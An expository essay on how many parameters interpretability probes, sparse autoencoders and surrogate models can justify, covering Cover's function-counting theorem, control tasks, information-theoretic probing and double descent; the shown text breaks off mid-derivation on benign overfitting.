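# How Many Parameters Interpretability Probes, Sparse Dictionaries and Surrogate Models Can Justify from the Available Data

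## Probes, sparse dictionaries and surrogate models, and what is fitted in each

Interpretability researchers try to work out what happens inside a trained neural network. They often do this by running the network on some text, recording the numbers it computes along the way, and fitting a second, simpler model to those records. The second model might predict whether a sentence is in French, break each record into a few recurring parts, or imitate a piece of the network. It has its own adjustable numbers, or parameters, sometimes more than the part of the network under study. A model with enough parameters can match almost any data, so interpretability researchers face the old statistical question of how many parameters the available data can justify.

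The records come from a fairly regular machine. A language model cuts its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, turns each token into a list of $d$ numbers, and passes these lists through a stack of layers. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, each layer adds something to the running list. Leaving out a normalisation step, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the update as

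$$a_\ell = a_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(a_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(a'_\ell),$$

where $a'_\ell$ is the running list after the attention term. The attention part moves information between token positions, and the MLP (multi-layer perceptron) transforms each position separately. The list of $d$ numbers at one layer for one token is an *activation*. A prompt of $T$ tokens therefore yields $T$ activations at every layer. After the last layer the network converts the final activation into *logits*, one score for each token in its vocabulary; a higher logit makes that token a likelier continuation. Take $d = 768$ as a running example. That is the width of the base version of BERT, a language model Google released in 2018, and of the smallest GPT-2. Larger models have widths in the thousands.

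### Three kinds of fitted model

A *probe* is a small model trained to predict a label from a network's activations, with the network held fixed. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, describes it as a function from the activations at some layer to a property of interest, such as a word's part of speech, with the labels coming from a separate annotated dataset. The simplest common version is linear:

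$$\hat y = w \cdot a + b.$$

The vector $w$ has $d$ entries and $b$ is a single number, so the probe has $d+1$ parameters, or 769 at width 768. This is its *nominal parameter count*, the number of adjustable numbers in the fitted model. (For a yes-or-no label researchers usually pass the output through a squashing function, which adds no parameters.) A probe with one hidden layer of $h$ units is more flexible:

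$$\hat y = v \cdot \sigma(Wa + c) + b.$$

Here $\sigma$ is a fixed nonlinear function. $W$ has $dh$ parameters, $c$ and $v$ have $h$ each, and $b$ is a single parameter, for a total of $dh + 2h + 1$. With only 100 hidden units, the probe has 77,001 parameters, about a hundred times as many as the linear probe.

Probes need a label decided in advance. A sparse dictionary does without one. It is a large set of directions, of which a few at a time add up to an approximation of each activation. The motivation is the superposition hypothesis, the idea that a network can represent more features than it has dimensions so long as few of them are active at once. The usual way to learn such a dictionary is a *sparse autoencoder*, which Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, write in two steps:

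$$z = \sigma(Ua + b), \qquad \hat a = Dz + c.$$

The first step turns an activation into $m$ strengths, most of them zero. The second multiplies each strength by its direction, a column of $D$, and adds up the results. Each entry of the dictionary, with its direction and its strength on a given token, is a *latent*. Training reduces the squared distance between $a$ and $\hat a$ while a penalty or a hard limit keeps the number of active latents small. $U$ and $D$ hold $md$ numbers each, $b$ holds $m$ and $c$ holds $d$, which gives $2md + m + d$. (Fixing every column of $D$ to length one, as is common, takes away $m$ of these.)

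At $d = 768$, a dictionary sixteen times as wide as the activation has 12,288 latents and 18.9 million parameters. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, remark that sparse dictionaries typically have more parameters than the original model has at the same layer. A standard transformer layer has about $4d^2$ weights in its attention part and $8d^2$ in its MLP. A dictionary with $m$ latents has about $2md$, so it has more parameters than the layer once $m$ passes $6d$. Shi and colleagues cite much larger dictionaries, with 16 million latents for OpenAI's GPT-4 and 34 million for Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet.

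A *surrogate model* is a simpler model fitted to answer questions about a network in its place. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) specifies one by the questions it should answer, the candidate models allowed, and how wrong answers are scored. (By that definition a probe is also a surrogate, though the word more often refers to stand-ins for part of the network's computation.) The parameter count depends on the surrogate's form. A transcoder imitates an MLP with the same two-step equation as a sparse autoencoder, except that its target is the MLP's output. Its count is again $2md + m + d$ when input and output have the same width. A circuit is a subset of the network's own components, chosen because it reproduces some behaviour. It may have no adjustable real numbers, but a parameter count of zero would understate how much choice goes into selecting it. GPT-2 small has 144 attention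 heads, so choosing which of them to keep means choosing among $2^{144}$ subsets, roughly $2 \times 10^{43}$.

### Fitting well and predicting well

*Training error* is a fitted model's error on the data used to fit it, and *held-out error* is its error on data set aside from fitting. The gap between them is easiest to see in a case small enough to solve by hand.

A linear probe on two-dimensional activations has three parameters, $w_1$, $w_2$ and $b$. If it is fitted to three prompts with activations $(0,0)$, $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ and labels $y_1$, $y_2$ and $y_3$, then setting $b = y_1$, $w_1 = y_2 - y_1$ and $w_2 = y_3 - y_1$ reproduces all three labels exactly, whatever they are. For a fourth prompt at $(1,1)$, the probe predicts $y_2 + y_3 - y_1$. If the label is the first coordinate, the training labels are 0, 1 and 0, and the prediction is 1, which is correct. If all four labels are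 instead set to 0 or 1 by fair coin tosses, the training error is still zero, but the expected squared error on the fourth prompt is 1, compared with 0.25 for always guessing one half.

The model has matched accidents of its training data, which increases its held-out error. This is called *overfitting*, and it can also happen with more than two dimensions. A linear fit with as many coefficients as observations reproduces any labels exactly, provided the observations are linearly independent (counting the constant term as a coordinate). At BERT's width, a linear fit can usually match the labels of 769 or fewer prompts perfectly, even if the labels are random.

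*Regularisation* is any device that limits this freedom during fitting. A common one adds a charge for large weights, so that training minimises

$$\sum_i (y_i - \hat y_i)^2 + \lambda \lVert w \rVert^2.$$

As $\lambda$ grows, the weights shrink towards zero and the probe's predictions approach the average training label, although its nominal parameter count stays at three. In the coin-toss case, this lowers the expected held-out error from 1 to one third. Where the label really was the first coordinate, the same penalty would replace a perfect prediction with that average, so researchers usually choose $\lambda$ by checking error on data not used in the fit.

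The same gap exists for surrogates. The error that matters is the average over all the questions the surrogate is supposed to answer, but a researcher can measure only the average over the questions actually tried. For sparse dictionaries, Sharkey and colleagues point out that making a dictionary ever larger and sparser ends with one latent per datapoint. The reconstruction would then be excellent, and the dictionary would be a copy of the data.

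### Predicting a label and describing the network

Held-out data can show that a probe predicts its label reliably. That is enough for some purposes, such as flagging French text in new documents from the same source. Researchers often also want to claim that the network represents the labelled property, or that it uses the property to produce its output, and those claims need more evidence.

A probe's accuracy on held-out data can be valid and still be weak evidence of anything the network learned. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* ran 300 sentences from IMDb, the film database, through a BERT with random weights, averaged the activations over each sentence, and trained a simple probe to predict whether the sentence was positive or negative. The probe achieved nontrivial accuracy in cross-validation, where each part of the data is held out in turn. Presumably the random layers preserved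 information about which words were in the sentence, and a few telling words are enough to guess sentiment better than chance. Shi and colleagues note more generally that a linear probe can already read broad families of functions of the input from randomly initialised networks.

How weak depends on how much the input reveals, which can differ between datasets. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, trained small transformers to pool the results of several studies of one effect. Each study came with its sampling variance, but the transformer had to infer from the results how much the true effects differed between studies. Garg then probed for the studies' total precision (on a log scale), which depends on that hidden quantity. In the largest model, the held-out $R^2$, the share of the target's variance that the probe predicts, was 0.64 on familiar data and 0.40 on data from a shifted distribution.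 The score fell because the shifted data were less informative, not because the representation had got worse. Garg had built the task, so the best possible scores were known. From the sampling variances alone, the best possible score was 0.01 before the shift and 0.09 after it; from the full input, it was 0.82 before and 0.47 after. The probe recovered 78% of the gap between these two limits on familiar data and 82% on shifted data.

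A probe's success does not show that the network *uses* what the probe finds. Testing that requires intervening on the network. Shi and colleagues describe work by Gurnee and colleagues, who found single neurons that detect French text in the Pythia family of open language models. How well such a neuron detects French seems to be a poor guide to how much the model depends on it. Removing one raised the loss (the model's prediction error) by 8% in a model with 70 million parameters, but by 0.2% in one with 6.9 billion.

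Belinkov reviews two other interventions with different results. Giulianelli and colleagues adjusted a language model's activations using a probe for subject–verb agreement, and the model did better on examples designed to assess agreement. Elazar and colleagues repeatedly trained linear probes for properties such as part of speech and removed the directions those probes relied on. They found that removing a property sometimes did little harm to the model's predictions, even when the property was easy to probe for. I think these results are compatible, because only some decodable properties affect the network's predictions, and a probe's accuracy alone doesn't show which ones do.

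The limit on a probe's size also depends on which of the two aims it serves. Extra parameters harm a probe used for prediction only if they raise held-out error. They can undermine a claim about representation even when they lower held-out error, because a flexible enough probe can compute the property from information that the network passed along without computing the property itself.

### Two numbers to compare

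The question is whether the fitted model has few degrees of freedom compared with the amount of independent information in the data. Both are harder to count than they look.

A model's nominal parameter count can overstate or understate its freedom to fit the data. The penalised probe above kept its three parameters while its predictions collapsed towards a single average, and only about 12 million of the 34 million latents in the Claude 3 Sonnet dictionary were ever active. The count is too low when a researcher tries a probe on each of 768 neurons and keeps the best, because that probe has only two parameters but was chosen from 768 candidates. Even if none of the neurons were related to the label, about 38 would pass the customary 5% significance test. Statisticians therefore use an effective parameter count, which is the number of parameters a fitting procedure really uses.

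Counting the data is also difficult, because observations are often not independent. The 18.9-million-parameter dictionary reconstructs 768 numbers per token, so 24,593 tokens supply as many numbers as it has parameters. That is perhaps forty pages of text, and forty pages of one novel would be a poor sample of what a language model can process. Neighbouring tokens share a context, and prompts often share a template. A researcher who inserts 50 names into each of 20 sentence templates has 1,000 prompts, but for some questions has little more than 20 separate observations. If near-copies of a prompt appear in both the training and held-out data, held-out error will look lower than it should. The effective sample size corrects for correlation between observations. It is the number of independent observations that would carry as much information as the correlated ones.

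Hewitt and Liang's work on memorisation supports keeping probes small, so that a high score reflects the activations more than the probe's capacity. Pimentel and colleagues argue instead for the best predictor available, however complex, because a weaker one underestimates the information in the activations. Voita and Titov would allow a probe of any size but penalise its complexity, by measuring how many bits it takes to transmit the labels given the activations. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls for identifiability, which means that perfect answers to the questions put to the network would single out one explanation.

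## The view that probes should have few parameters

The argument for small probes is that a flexible probe may compute a property that the network itself never computed. A probe that can only take a weighted sum of its inputs is less able to do this.

Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, made an early version of this argument for image classifiers. A deep network rearranges the information in an image so that its last layer, a linear classifier, can use it. Measuring the amount of information would miss this, because the data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory, implies that no layer can contain more information about the label than the layer before it. By that measure, the raw pixels would always be the best representation. Alain and Bengio therefore trained a linear probe on each layer to measure how usable the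 information was to a linear classifier. Training a linear probe is also a convex problem, so it cannot get stuck in a poor local minimum, and a bad score is unlikely to come from unlucky training.

In ResNet-50, an image classifier trained on the 1,000 categories of ImageNet, the probes' validation error was 0.99 at the input, 0.76 after the seventh of sixteen blocks and 0.31 after the last. The later probes were also larger. Alain and Bengio pooled each channel over the whole image into one number, and the number of channels increases from 3 at the input to 2,048 at the end, so the probes grew from 4,000 parameters to about two million. Some of the improvement could come from their size, but probably not most of it, because error fell from 0.77 to 0.51 across six blocks of the same width and rose slightly at one point where the width doubled.

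Alain and Bengio worried about the size of their probes. The first layers of the Inception v3 classifier have a few million features each, and a single linear probe on one of them would take more storage than the entire network, so they used a random subset of the features. They also warned that a probe that could fit random labels would make the measurement meaningless.

### How many random labels a linear probe can fit

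Thomas Cover's 1965 theorem gives the probability that a linear classifier can fit random labels. Each of $n$ points in $d$ dimensions is labeled plus or minus by a fair coin toss, and the classifier fits the labels if some hyperplane through the origin has every plus on one side and every minus on the other. The theorem assumes that the points are in general position, meaning that any $d$ or fewer of them are linearly independent. *Statistical learning theory of structured data* (2020) calls this a rather weak condition, and points drawn independently from a Gaussian distribution meet it with probability 1.

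Let $C(n,d)$ be the number of labellings, out of $2^n$, that a hyperplane can separate. A single point can go either way, so $C(1,d) = 2$. Rotondo, Cosentino Lagomarsino and Gherardi (2019), in *Counting the learnable functions of structured data*, derive the rest by adding one point at a time. Take a separable labelling of the first $n$ points. If one of the hyperplanes that separate it passes exactly through the new point, a slight tilt puts that point on either side, and the old labelling extends to two new ones. Otherwise the new point can only be on one side, and the labelling extends to one. A hyperplane forced through the new point has one dimension less to vary in, so $C(n,d-1)$ labellings are of the kind that extends to two. Therefore

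$$C(n+1,d) = C(n,d) + C(n,d-1).$$

This is the rule that generates Pascal's triangle, and its solution is

$$C(n,d) = 2\sum_{i=0}^{d-1}\binom{n-1}{i}.$$

For four points in the plane this gives 8 of the 16 labellings. Dividing by $2^n$ gives the probability of separation:

$$P(n,d) = \frac{1}{2^{\,n-1}}\sum_{i=0}^{d-1}\binom{n-1}{i}.$$

That is also the chance that $n-1$ fair coin tosses give at most $d-1$ heads.

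Many language models with seven or eight billion parameters have activations of width 4,096. At that width separation is certain for up to 4,096 prompts, since 4,095 tosses cannot give more than 4,095 heads. The chance is still about 98% at 8,000 prompts. It is exactly 50% at 8,192 and about 1% at 8,400. The drop is steep because the number of heads in 8,000 tosses usually stays within 90 of its average. If the points arrive one at a time, the expected number that a hyperplane can separate is $2d$, as Mehlig (2019), in *Artificial Neural Networks*, notes, and $2d$ is also the average wait for the $d$-th head. (A probe with a constant term has one more dimension, which moves the halfway point to 8,194.)

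With fewer than 8,000 labelled prompts, a perfect fit to the training data is therefore almost no evidence that the labels are related to the activations, though accuracy on held-out data is still evidence of this.

Separation also means that logistic regression, the usual way of training a probe, has no best set of weights. Logistic regression turns the linear score into a probability, $\sigma(w \cdot a + b)$, and looks for the weights that make the training labels most probable. If a hyperplane separates the labels, doubling $w$ and $b$ makes every training label more probable still. An optimiser will return some weights anyway, but their size depends on when it stopped. Candès and Sur (2018), in *The Phase Transition for the Existence of the Maximum Likelihood Estimate*, recall the general rule that this maximum likelihood estimate exists only if the two classes overlap. For balanced random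 labels, the threshold is $d/n = 1/2$, as in Cover's theorem.

Candès and Sur then calculated how far the threshold falls, for Gaussian features, when the labels are unbalanced or depend on the features. With 90% of the labels on one side and no real signal, it is 0.255, so a probe of width 4,096 needs about 16,100 prompts before the estimate exists. In simulations with 4,000 observations, the estimate existed in every trial when $d/n$ was below 0.24 and in none when it was above 0.28. The threshold falls to zero as the signal becomes infinitely strong. Data can therefore be separable because the probe has too many parameters for the number of prompts or because the label is easy to read, and a researcher can't tell which from the training fit. *The existence of maximum likelihood estimate* (2019) extends the result to a broader family of feature distributions and to other models of yes-or-no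 outcomes.

Real activations have more structure than Gaussian noise, and if they lie in a subspace, its dimension replaces $d$ in Cover's formula. In *Function-Counting Theory for Low-Dimensional Data Structures*, Häberle and Bölcskei (2026) extend this to data made of several low-dimensional pieces, and find a threshold of twice the smallest number of dimensions that any piece spans. A set of prompts whose activations spanned only 200 dimensions would reach this threshold at 400 prompts. But this helps only if the activations don't vary at all outside those dimensions. Candès and Sur's threshold doesn't depend on how much the features vary, so a direction in which activations hardly vary counts as much as any other, as long as the probe can put a very large weight on it.

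Near-copies work in the opposite direction. Rotondo and colleagues counted labellings for points that come in pairs, where both members of a pair must have the same label. If $\rho$ is the cosine similarity within a pair, a hyperplane can separate about

$$\frac{2}{3-2\Psi}\ \text{pairs per dimension}, \qquad \Psi = \frac{2}{\pi}\arctan\sqrt{\frac{1+\rho}{1-\rho}}.$$

At $\rho = 0.9$ this is 1.55, or about 6,400 pairs at width 4,096. A linear probe could therefore still fit random labels perfectly on 6,000 such pairs, although a researcher might think that their 12,000 prompts were safely past 8,192, twice the width.

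### Control tasks

Cover's theorem concerns labels the probe has already seen. In text, memorisation can also raise the score on held-out data, because many of the same words appear there. A probe that has learned a tag for each word in its training sentences will often tag new sentences correctly, even if the activations contain no grammatical information beyond the identity of the word.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, built a test for this. They paired part-of-speech tagging, which has 45 possible tags, with a second task that uses the same inputs and tags. For each distinct word, they drew one tag at random, roughly in proportion to how common the tags are, and gave it to every occurrence of that word, so "dog" might be labelled a preposition throughout. A probe can learn these labels only by recognising each word from its activation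 and remembering its tag. On words absent from the training data, it can do no better than chance.

They trained each kind of probe on both tasks and defined its *selectivity* as

$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}.$$

The activations came from the first layer of ELMo, a 2018 recurrent language model, run on about 40,000 training sentences from the Penn Treebank, a hand-annotated English corpus. The MLP probes had hidden layers of 1,000 units by default.

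| Probe | Part of speech (%) | Control (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| MLP, one hidden layer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| MLP, two hidden layers | 97.3 | 93.2 | 4.2 |
| Linear, restricted | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| MLP, one hidden layer, restricted | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |
| MLP, two hidden layers, restricted | 97.2 | 81.7 | 15.4 |

Replacing the linear probe with an MLP added 0.1 points on the real task and more than 21 on the arbitrary one. This is probably the best evidence for small probes. Someone who saw only the real-task results would conclude that the choice of probe hardly matters.

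In a second task, probes had to predict which other word in the sentence each word depends on grammatically. For the control, Hewitt and Liang randomly assigned each distinct word one of three rules: always choose itself, always choose the first word, or always choose the last. The simplest probe for this task, a bilinear one that scored pairs of activations with a single matrix, got 89.0% on the real task and 82.4% on the control. An MLP with one hidden layer got 92.3% on the real task and slightly more, 93.0%, on the control.

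Hewitt and Liang tried five ways of restricting the probes. Shrinking the hidden layer, or limiting the rank of a linear probe's weight matrix, reduced memorisation with almost no loss of accuracy. Penalising large weights did the same, but only at some penalty strengths. Training on a tenth or a hundredth of the sentences helped for parts of speech, presumably because a general rule takes fewer examples to learn than a list of words, but it greatly reduced accuracy on grammatical dependencies. Stopping training early did little for parts of speech and helped somewhat for the MLPs on dependencies. Dropout, which zeroes random inputs during training and was then the most popular method, raised the linear probe's selectivity from 26.0 to 29.8 and lowered the two-layer MLP's from 4.2 to 3.4.

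The restricted probes also show that probes with similar numbers of parameters can differ in how well they fit a control task. The restricted linear probe had rank 10, or about 10,700 parameters at ELMo's width of 1,024. Hewitt and Liang give the hidden layer of the restricted one-layer MLP as 10 units in one place and 45 in another. With 10 units, the MLP also has about 10,700 parameters, and with 45 it has about 48,000, close to the unrestricted linear probe's 46,000. The MLP reached 80.6% on the control task, compared with 64.0% for the restricted linear probe and 71.2% for the unrestricted one, so it scored well above a linear probe of similar size whichever hidden-layer size is correct.

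Ranking layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can reverse their order. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but less selective (26.0 against 31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer's higher accuracy comes from word identity, which is easier to decode from that layer.

### Limits of control tasks

This result also exposes a weakness of the measure. Accuracy on the control task depends on how easily the probe can identify words from the activations, as well as on the probe's capacity. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), for example, a prompt to the language model replaces the separate probe. This method scored 74.48% on a part-of-speech control task, 19.80 points below its score on the real task. That gap would make it the least selective probe in the comparison, although the paper's other tests suggested the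 opposite. The paper's explanation is that the representation may still help solve the control task even though the labels are random. Pimentel and colleagues object in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) that giving each word a fixed label makes the control task unlike real language, where "love" can be a noun or a verb.

Control tasks are harder to design for properties of whole sentences, as Belinkov points out, because whole sentences rarely recur. Barez and colleagues describe a control task as one that assigns random labels to inputs. *Does My Representation Capture X?* (Ferreira, Rozanova and colleagues, 2021) presents Probe-Ably, probing software that by default gives each example a random label. If every example has its own random label and no example recurs, nothing a probe memorises in training can help it on held-out data. Large and small probes would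 both score at chance on the control task, so it could not distinguish them by how much they can memorise, and selectivity would reduce to accuracy minus chance.

The random labels have to be attached to something that recurs. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) attaches them to position. Its probes predict whether a hidden state taken from a model's written reasoning will recover the right answer when patched into another run. States from early positions succeed more often than states from late ones. One control gives every state at a position the same random label, so a probe can predict the labels only by identifying the state's position. Another shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. Against this second control, all 50 probes had positive selectivity, averaging 0.284 for LLaMA 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B.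 Selectivity is measured here in AUROC, the chance that a probe ranks a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure. These results are decent evidence that the probes use more information than position.

### Making a linear probe smaller

One objection to preferring linear probes is that they have many parameters when the representation has thousands of dimensions. At width 4,096, a linear probe can fit 8,000 random labels, and Hewitt and Liang's linear probe reached 71.2% accuracy on arbitrary tags. They concluded that all their default probes, including the linear ones, had more capacity than they needed. Anyone who accepts the argument for small probes should therefore restrict linear probes further.

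One way to reduce a probe's parameters is to limit the rank of its weight matrix. A probe for $T$ labels has a $T \times d$ weight matrix. Writing it as a $T \times \ell$ matrix times an $\ell \times d$ matrix forces the probe to reduce each activation to $\ell$ numbers before choosing a label. The rank can never exceed $T$, so this doesn't help with a yes-or-no probe, whose single weight vector already has rank 1.

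*Pareto Probing* (2020) therefore also uses the nuclear norm, the sum of the singular values of $W$:

$$\lVert W \rVert_* = \sum_i \sigma_i(W).$$

Singular values measure how strongly the matrix acts along each of its independent directions. A matrix with singular values 10, 0.1 and 0.1 has rank 3, although it acts almost entirely along one direction, and its nuclear norm, the sum of these values, is 10.2. Researchers add $\lambda\lVert W \rVert_*$ to the training loss and vary $\lambda$. For a yes-or-no probe, the nuclear norm is the length of the weight vector, so this term is an ordinary penalty on large weights. The penalty gives logistic regression a finite solution even when the data are separable. It also discourages the probe from relying on directions in which activations hardly vary, since using them takes very large weights.

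Another option is to limit the number of inputs. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) trains *k-sparse* probes, which are linear classifiers with at most $k$ non-zero weights. The method first keeps the neurons whose average activation differs most between the two classes. It then narrows these to $k$ by repeatedly retraining and dropping the smallest weights, or by an exact search when $k$ is small. Finally, it fits a logistic probe to the remaining neurons.

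Choosing the neurons is itself a form of fitting, but Cover's formula shows that the restriction is still severe. There are $\binom{d}{k}$ ways to choose $k$ neurons, and each choice can separate at most $C(n,k)$ labellings, so a $k$-sparse probe can separate at most

$$\binom{d}{k}\,C(n,k)$$

of the $2^n$ labellings. With $d = 4{,}096$, $k = 10$ and $n = 160$, this works out at fewer than one in 10,000. A probe free to pick any ten neurons out of 4,096 will almost never fit 160 random labels, whereas an unrestricted one will usually fit 8,000.

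A *difference-of-means probe*, or mass-mean probe, keeps all $d$ weights but takes away the freedom to optimise them. The researcher averages the activations in each class and uses the difference as the weight vector:

$$\theta = \mu_1 - \mu_0, \qquad \hat y = \sigma(\theta \cdot a).$$

*The Geometry of Truth* (2023) introduces this probe for true and false statements and reports that it identifies truth directions better than other linear probes. *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026) applies it to grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. It fits each probe to 1,600 sentences and repeats the procedure on 100 random subsets.

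We can estimate how much a difference-of-means probe memorises in an idealised case where the activations are independent Gaussian noise, with the same variance in every direction, and the labels are random and balanced. Each training point is part of its own class average, which pulls its score towards its own label. The pull is proportional to $d$, while the noise from the other points is proportional to $\sqrt{nd}$, so the expected training accuracy is about $\Phi(\sqrt{d/n})$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. At width $d = 4{,}096$ with $n = 8{,}000$ prompts, this is 76%, whereas a freely trained linear probe has a 98% chance of fitting the labels perfectly. With 1,600 prompts, the difference-of-means probe's expected accuracy rises to about 95%. The probe is much less flexible than its parameter count suggests, but when there are few prompts, its training accuracy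 is still very weak evidence that it has found a real signal.

### What a linear probe can miss

The other main objection is that a network may store information in a form that no linear probe can read. Suppose an activation has two coordinates, each either $+1$ or $-1$, and the label is whether their signs agree. No straight line gets more than three of the four cases right. Two hidden units are enough for an MLP, because

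$$\max(0,\,a_1+a_2) + \max(0,\,-a_1-a_2)$$

equals 2 when the signs agree and 0 when they differ. Someone using only linear probes would wrongly report that the information was missing.

Defenders of small probes can reply that the MLP probe did the comparing, so its success doesn't show that the network ever did. Something similar happened with a transformer trained on Othello moves. Linear probes failed to recover whether each square was black, white or empty, but MLP probes succeeded. Neel Nanda later found that linear probes work well with the labels "belongs to the player about to move", "belongs to the opponent" and "empty". A piece is black if it belongs to the mover and Black is to move, or if it belongs to the opponent and White is to move. Colour therefore has the same structure as the sign example, and the MLP probes could compute it by combining two simpler facts. The linear probes'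 failure was useful because it indicated that the researchers had chosen the wrong labels.

That reply won't always be available. On grammatical dependencies, Hewitt and Liang's most accurate probes were MLPs even after they had tuned every probe for selectivity. The two-layer MLP reached 92.8%, against 91.0% for the bilinear probe. They took this to suggest that a bilinear probe cannot reach some of ELMo's information about syntax, and accepted that an MLP may sometimes be the better choice, provided the researcher also restricts it. For other properties, the extra flexibility doesn't seem to help. *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026) compared four kinds of probe for telling true statements from false ones, with a fifth of the data held out. Logistic regression and a linear support vector machine were the most accurate, the difference-of-means probe did reasonably well, and the MLP was weaker.

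## The view that the best predictor should be used, whatever its size

A small probe can miss information that a representation contains. Pimentel and colleagues therefore argue in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* that researchers should use whichever probe predicts best on new data, however many parameters it has.

Their argument depends on what probing is for. They define it as estimating the *mutual information* between an activation $A$ and a label $Y$, which is the number of bits by which knowing the activation reduces uncertainty about the label:

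$$I(Y;A) = H(Y) - H(Y\mid A).$$

The entropy $H(Y)$ is the uncertainty about the label beforehand, and $H(Y\mid A)$ is what remains for someone who knows the activation. Calculating $H(Y\mid A)$ requires the true probability $p(Y\mid A)$ of each label, which nobody has. A probe supplies its own probabilities $q(Y\mid A)$ instead, and its average loss on new data is the cross-entropy

$$H_q(Y\mid A) = \mathbb{E}\big[-\log_2 q(Y\mid A)\big] = H(Y\mid A) + \mathbb{E}\left[\log_2\frac{p(Y\mid A)}{q(Y\mid A)}\right].$$

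The last term is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the probe's probabilities are from the true ones. It is never negative, so

$$I(Y;A) \ge H(Y) - H_q(Y\mid A).$$

Every probe gives a lower bound on the information, and the probe with the lowest loss on new data gives the tightest one.

On this definition, overfitting can't inflate the estimate, provided the loss comes from held-out data. Suppose the labels are coin tosses, so the true information is zero. A wide linear probe can fit a few thousand of them perfectly, and judging by its training loss, the activations would contain the full 1 bit. On new prompts it is wrong half the time. If it always gives 90% probability to one label, its held-out loss is 1.74 bits and the bound is −0.74 bits, which is correct but uninformative because information can't be negative.

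Pimentel and colleagues also see no difference between a probe that has learned the task and a representation that contains the information. They don't think memorisation should count against a probe, since knowing a language involves memorising words. This is their main disagreement with using control tasks to choose probes.

They tested the method on multilingual BERT in eleven languages. For each estimate they trained 50 MLP probes of various sizes, kept the one with the lowest validation loss, and measured its loss on a test set. English part-of-speech tags had an entropy of 3.61 bits and the best probe's loss was 0.23 bits, so the activations contained at least 3.38 bits of information about the tags. A probe on fastText, which gives each word one fixed vector whatever its context, had a loss of 0.39 bits.

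In six of the languages, however, the BERT probe did no better than the fastText probe. In Turkish its loss was 0.36 bits, against 0.23 for fastText. BERT's activations can't contain less information than the fastText vectors, because in principle they reveal which word is present, and the word determines its fastText vector. The paper attributes the result to the difficulty of learning this from a finite training set. Even the best of 50 probes can therefore give a loose lower bound on the information in a representation, and comparing two such bounds doesn't show which representation contains more.

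### The sentence already has the information

The definition has a consequence that its authors accept. By the data processing inequality, activations can't contain more information about a label than the sentence $S$ that produced them. If every word in every sentence also gets a different activation, someone could in principle recover the sentence from its activations. Writing $f$ for the network,

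$$I(Y;S) \ge I(Y;f(S)) \ge I(Y;f^{-1}(f(S))) = I(Y;S),$$

so the activations contain exactly as much information as the sentence. The assumption is mild, since activations are continuous vectors and two sentences are very unlikely to produce the same one (ignoring rounding).

Pimentel and colleagues conclude that we would learn about language from a perfect probe, but nothing about BERT. The same proof applies to a network with random weights, as long as its activations stay distinct. Mutual information therefore can't distinguish a trained network from an untrained one, and I think that is a good reason not to use it as evidence of what training achieved.

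### Predicting well with more parameters than observations

The view that the best predictor should be used supports large probes only if they predict well. Statisticians have found that they can, even when they fit noisy training labels exactly.

With more parameters than observations, many weight vectors fit the training labels. *Minimum-norm interpolation* picks the shortest one:

$$\hat w = X^\top (XX^\top)^{-1} y,$$

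where the rows of $X$ are the $n$ training activations and $y$ holds their labels. A penalty on large weights gives the same answer as its strength shrinks to zero.

The simplest case assumes that activations are Gaussian with variance 1 in each of $d$ independent directions, and that the label is $w^* \cdot a$ plus noise of variance $\sigma^2$. The probe's expected squared error, beyond that of the best linear predictor, is then

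$$\lVert w^*\rVert^2\left(1-\frac{n}{d}\right) + \sigma^2\frac{n}{d-n-1} \quad (n < d-1), \qquad \sigma^2\frac{d}{n-d-1} \quad (n > d+1).$$

The $\lVert w^*\rVert^2$ term is signal the probe misses, and the $\sigma^2$ terms come from fitting noise. Their values at width 4,096 are as follows.

| Prompts | Signal missed | Error from noise, in multiples of $\sigma^2$ |
|---|---|---|
| 410 | 90% | 0.11 |
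| 2,048 | 50% | 1.0 |
| 4,000 | 2% | 42 |
| 4,200 | 0% | 40 |
| 8,192 | 0% | 1.0 |
| 40,960 | 0% | 0.11 |

Going from 2,048 prompts to 4,000 makes the error from noise 42 times larger. When the numbers of parameters and observations are about equal, the probe has almost no choice of weights that fit the data, and it needs enormous ones to fit noise along directions that the training activations hardly cover. With far fewer prompts, it can fit the same noise with small weights. Researchers usually plot the error as the number of parameters increases and the data stay fixed. The error falls, rises to a peak where the numbers of parameters and observations are equal, and falls again, a pattern called *double descent*. Hastie, Montanari and colleagues (2019) found this pattern for linear features and for features computed by a random one-layer network in *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless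 Least Squares Interpolation*.

In this simple case interpolation isn't harmless, because a probe with few enough prompts to avoid the noise also misses most of the signal. Bartlett, Long and colleagues (2019), in *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression*, worked out when it can be harmless. The answer depends on the spectrum of the activations, meaning their variances $\lambda_1 \ge \lambda_2 \ge \dots$ along their principal directions. Up to a constant factor, the error from noise is

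$$\sigma^2\left(\frac{k}{n} + \frac{n}{R_k}\right), \qquad R_k = \frac{\left(\sum_{i>k}\lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_{i>k}\lambda_i^2}.$$

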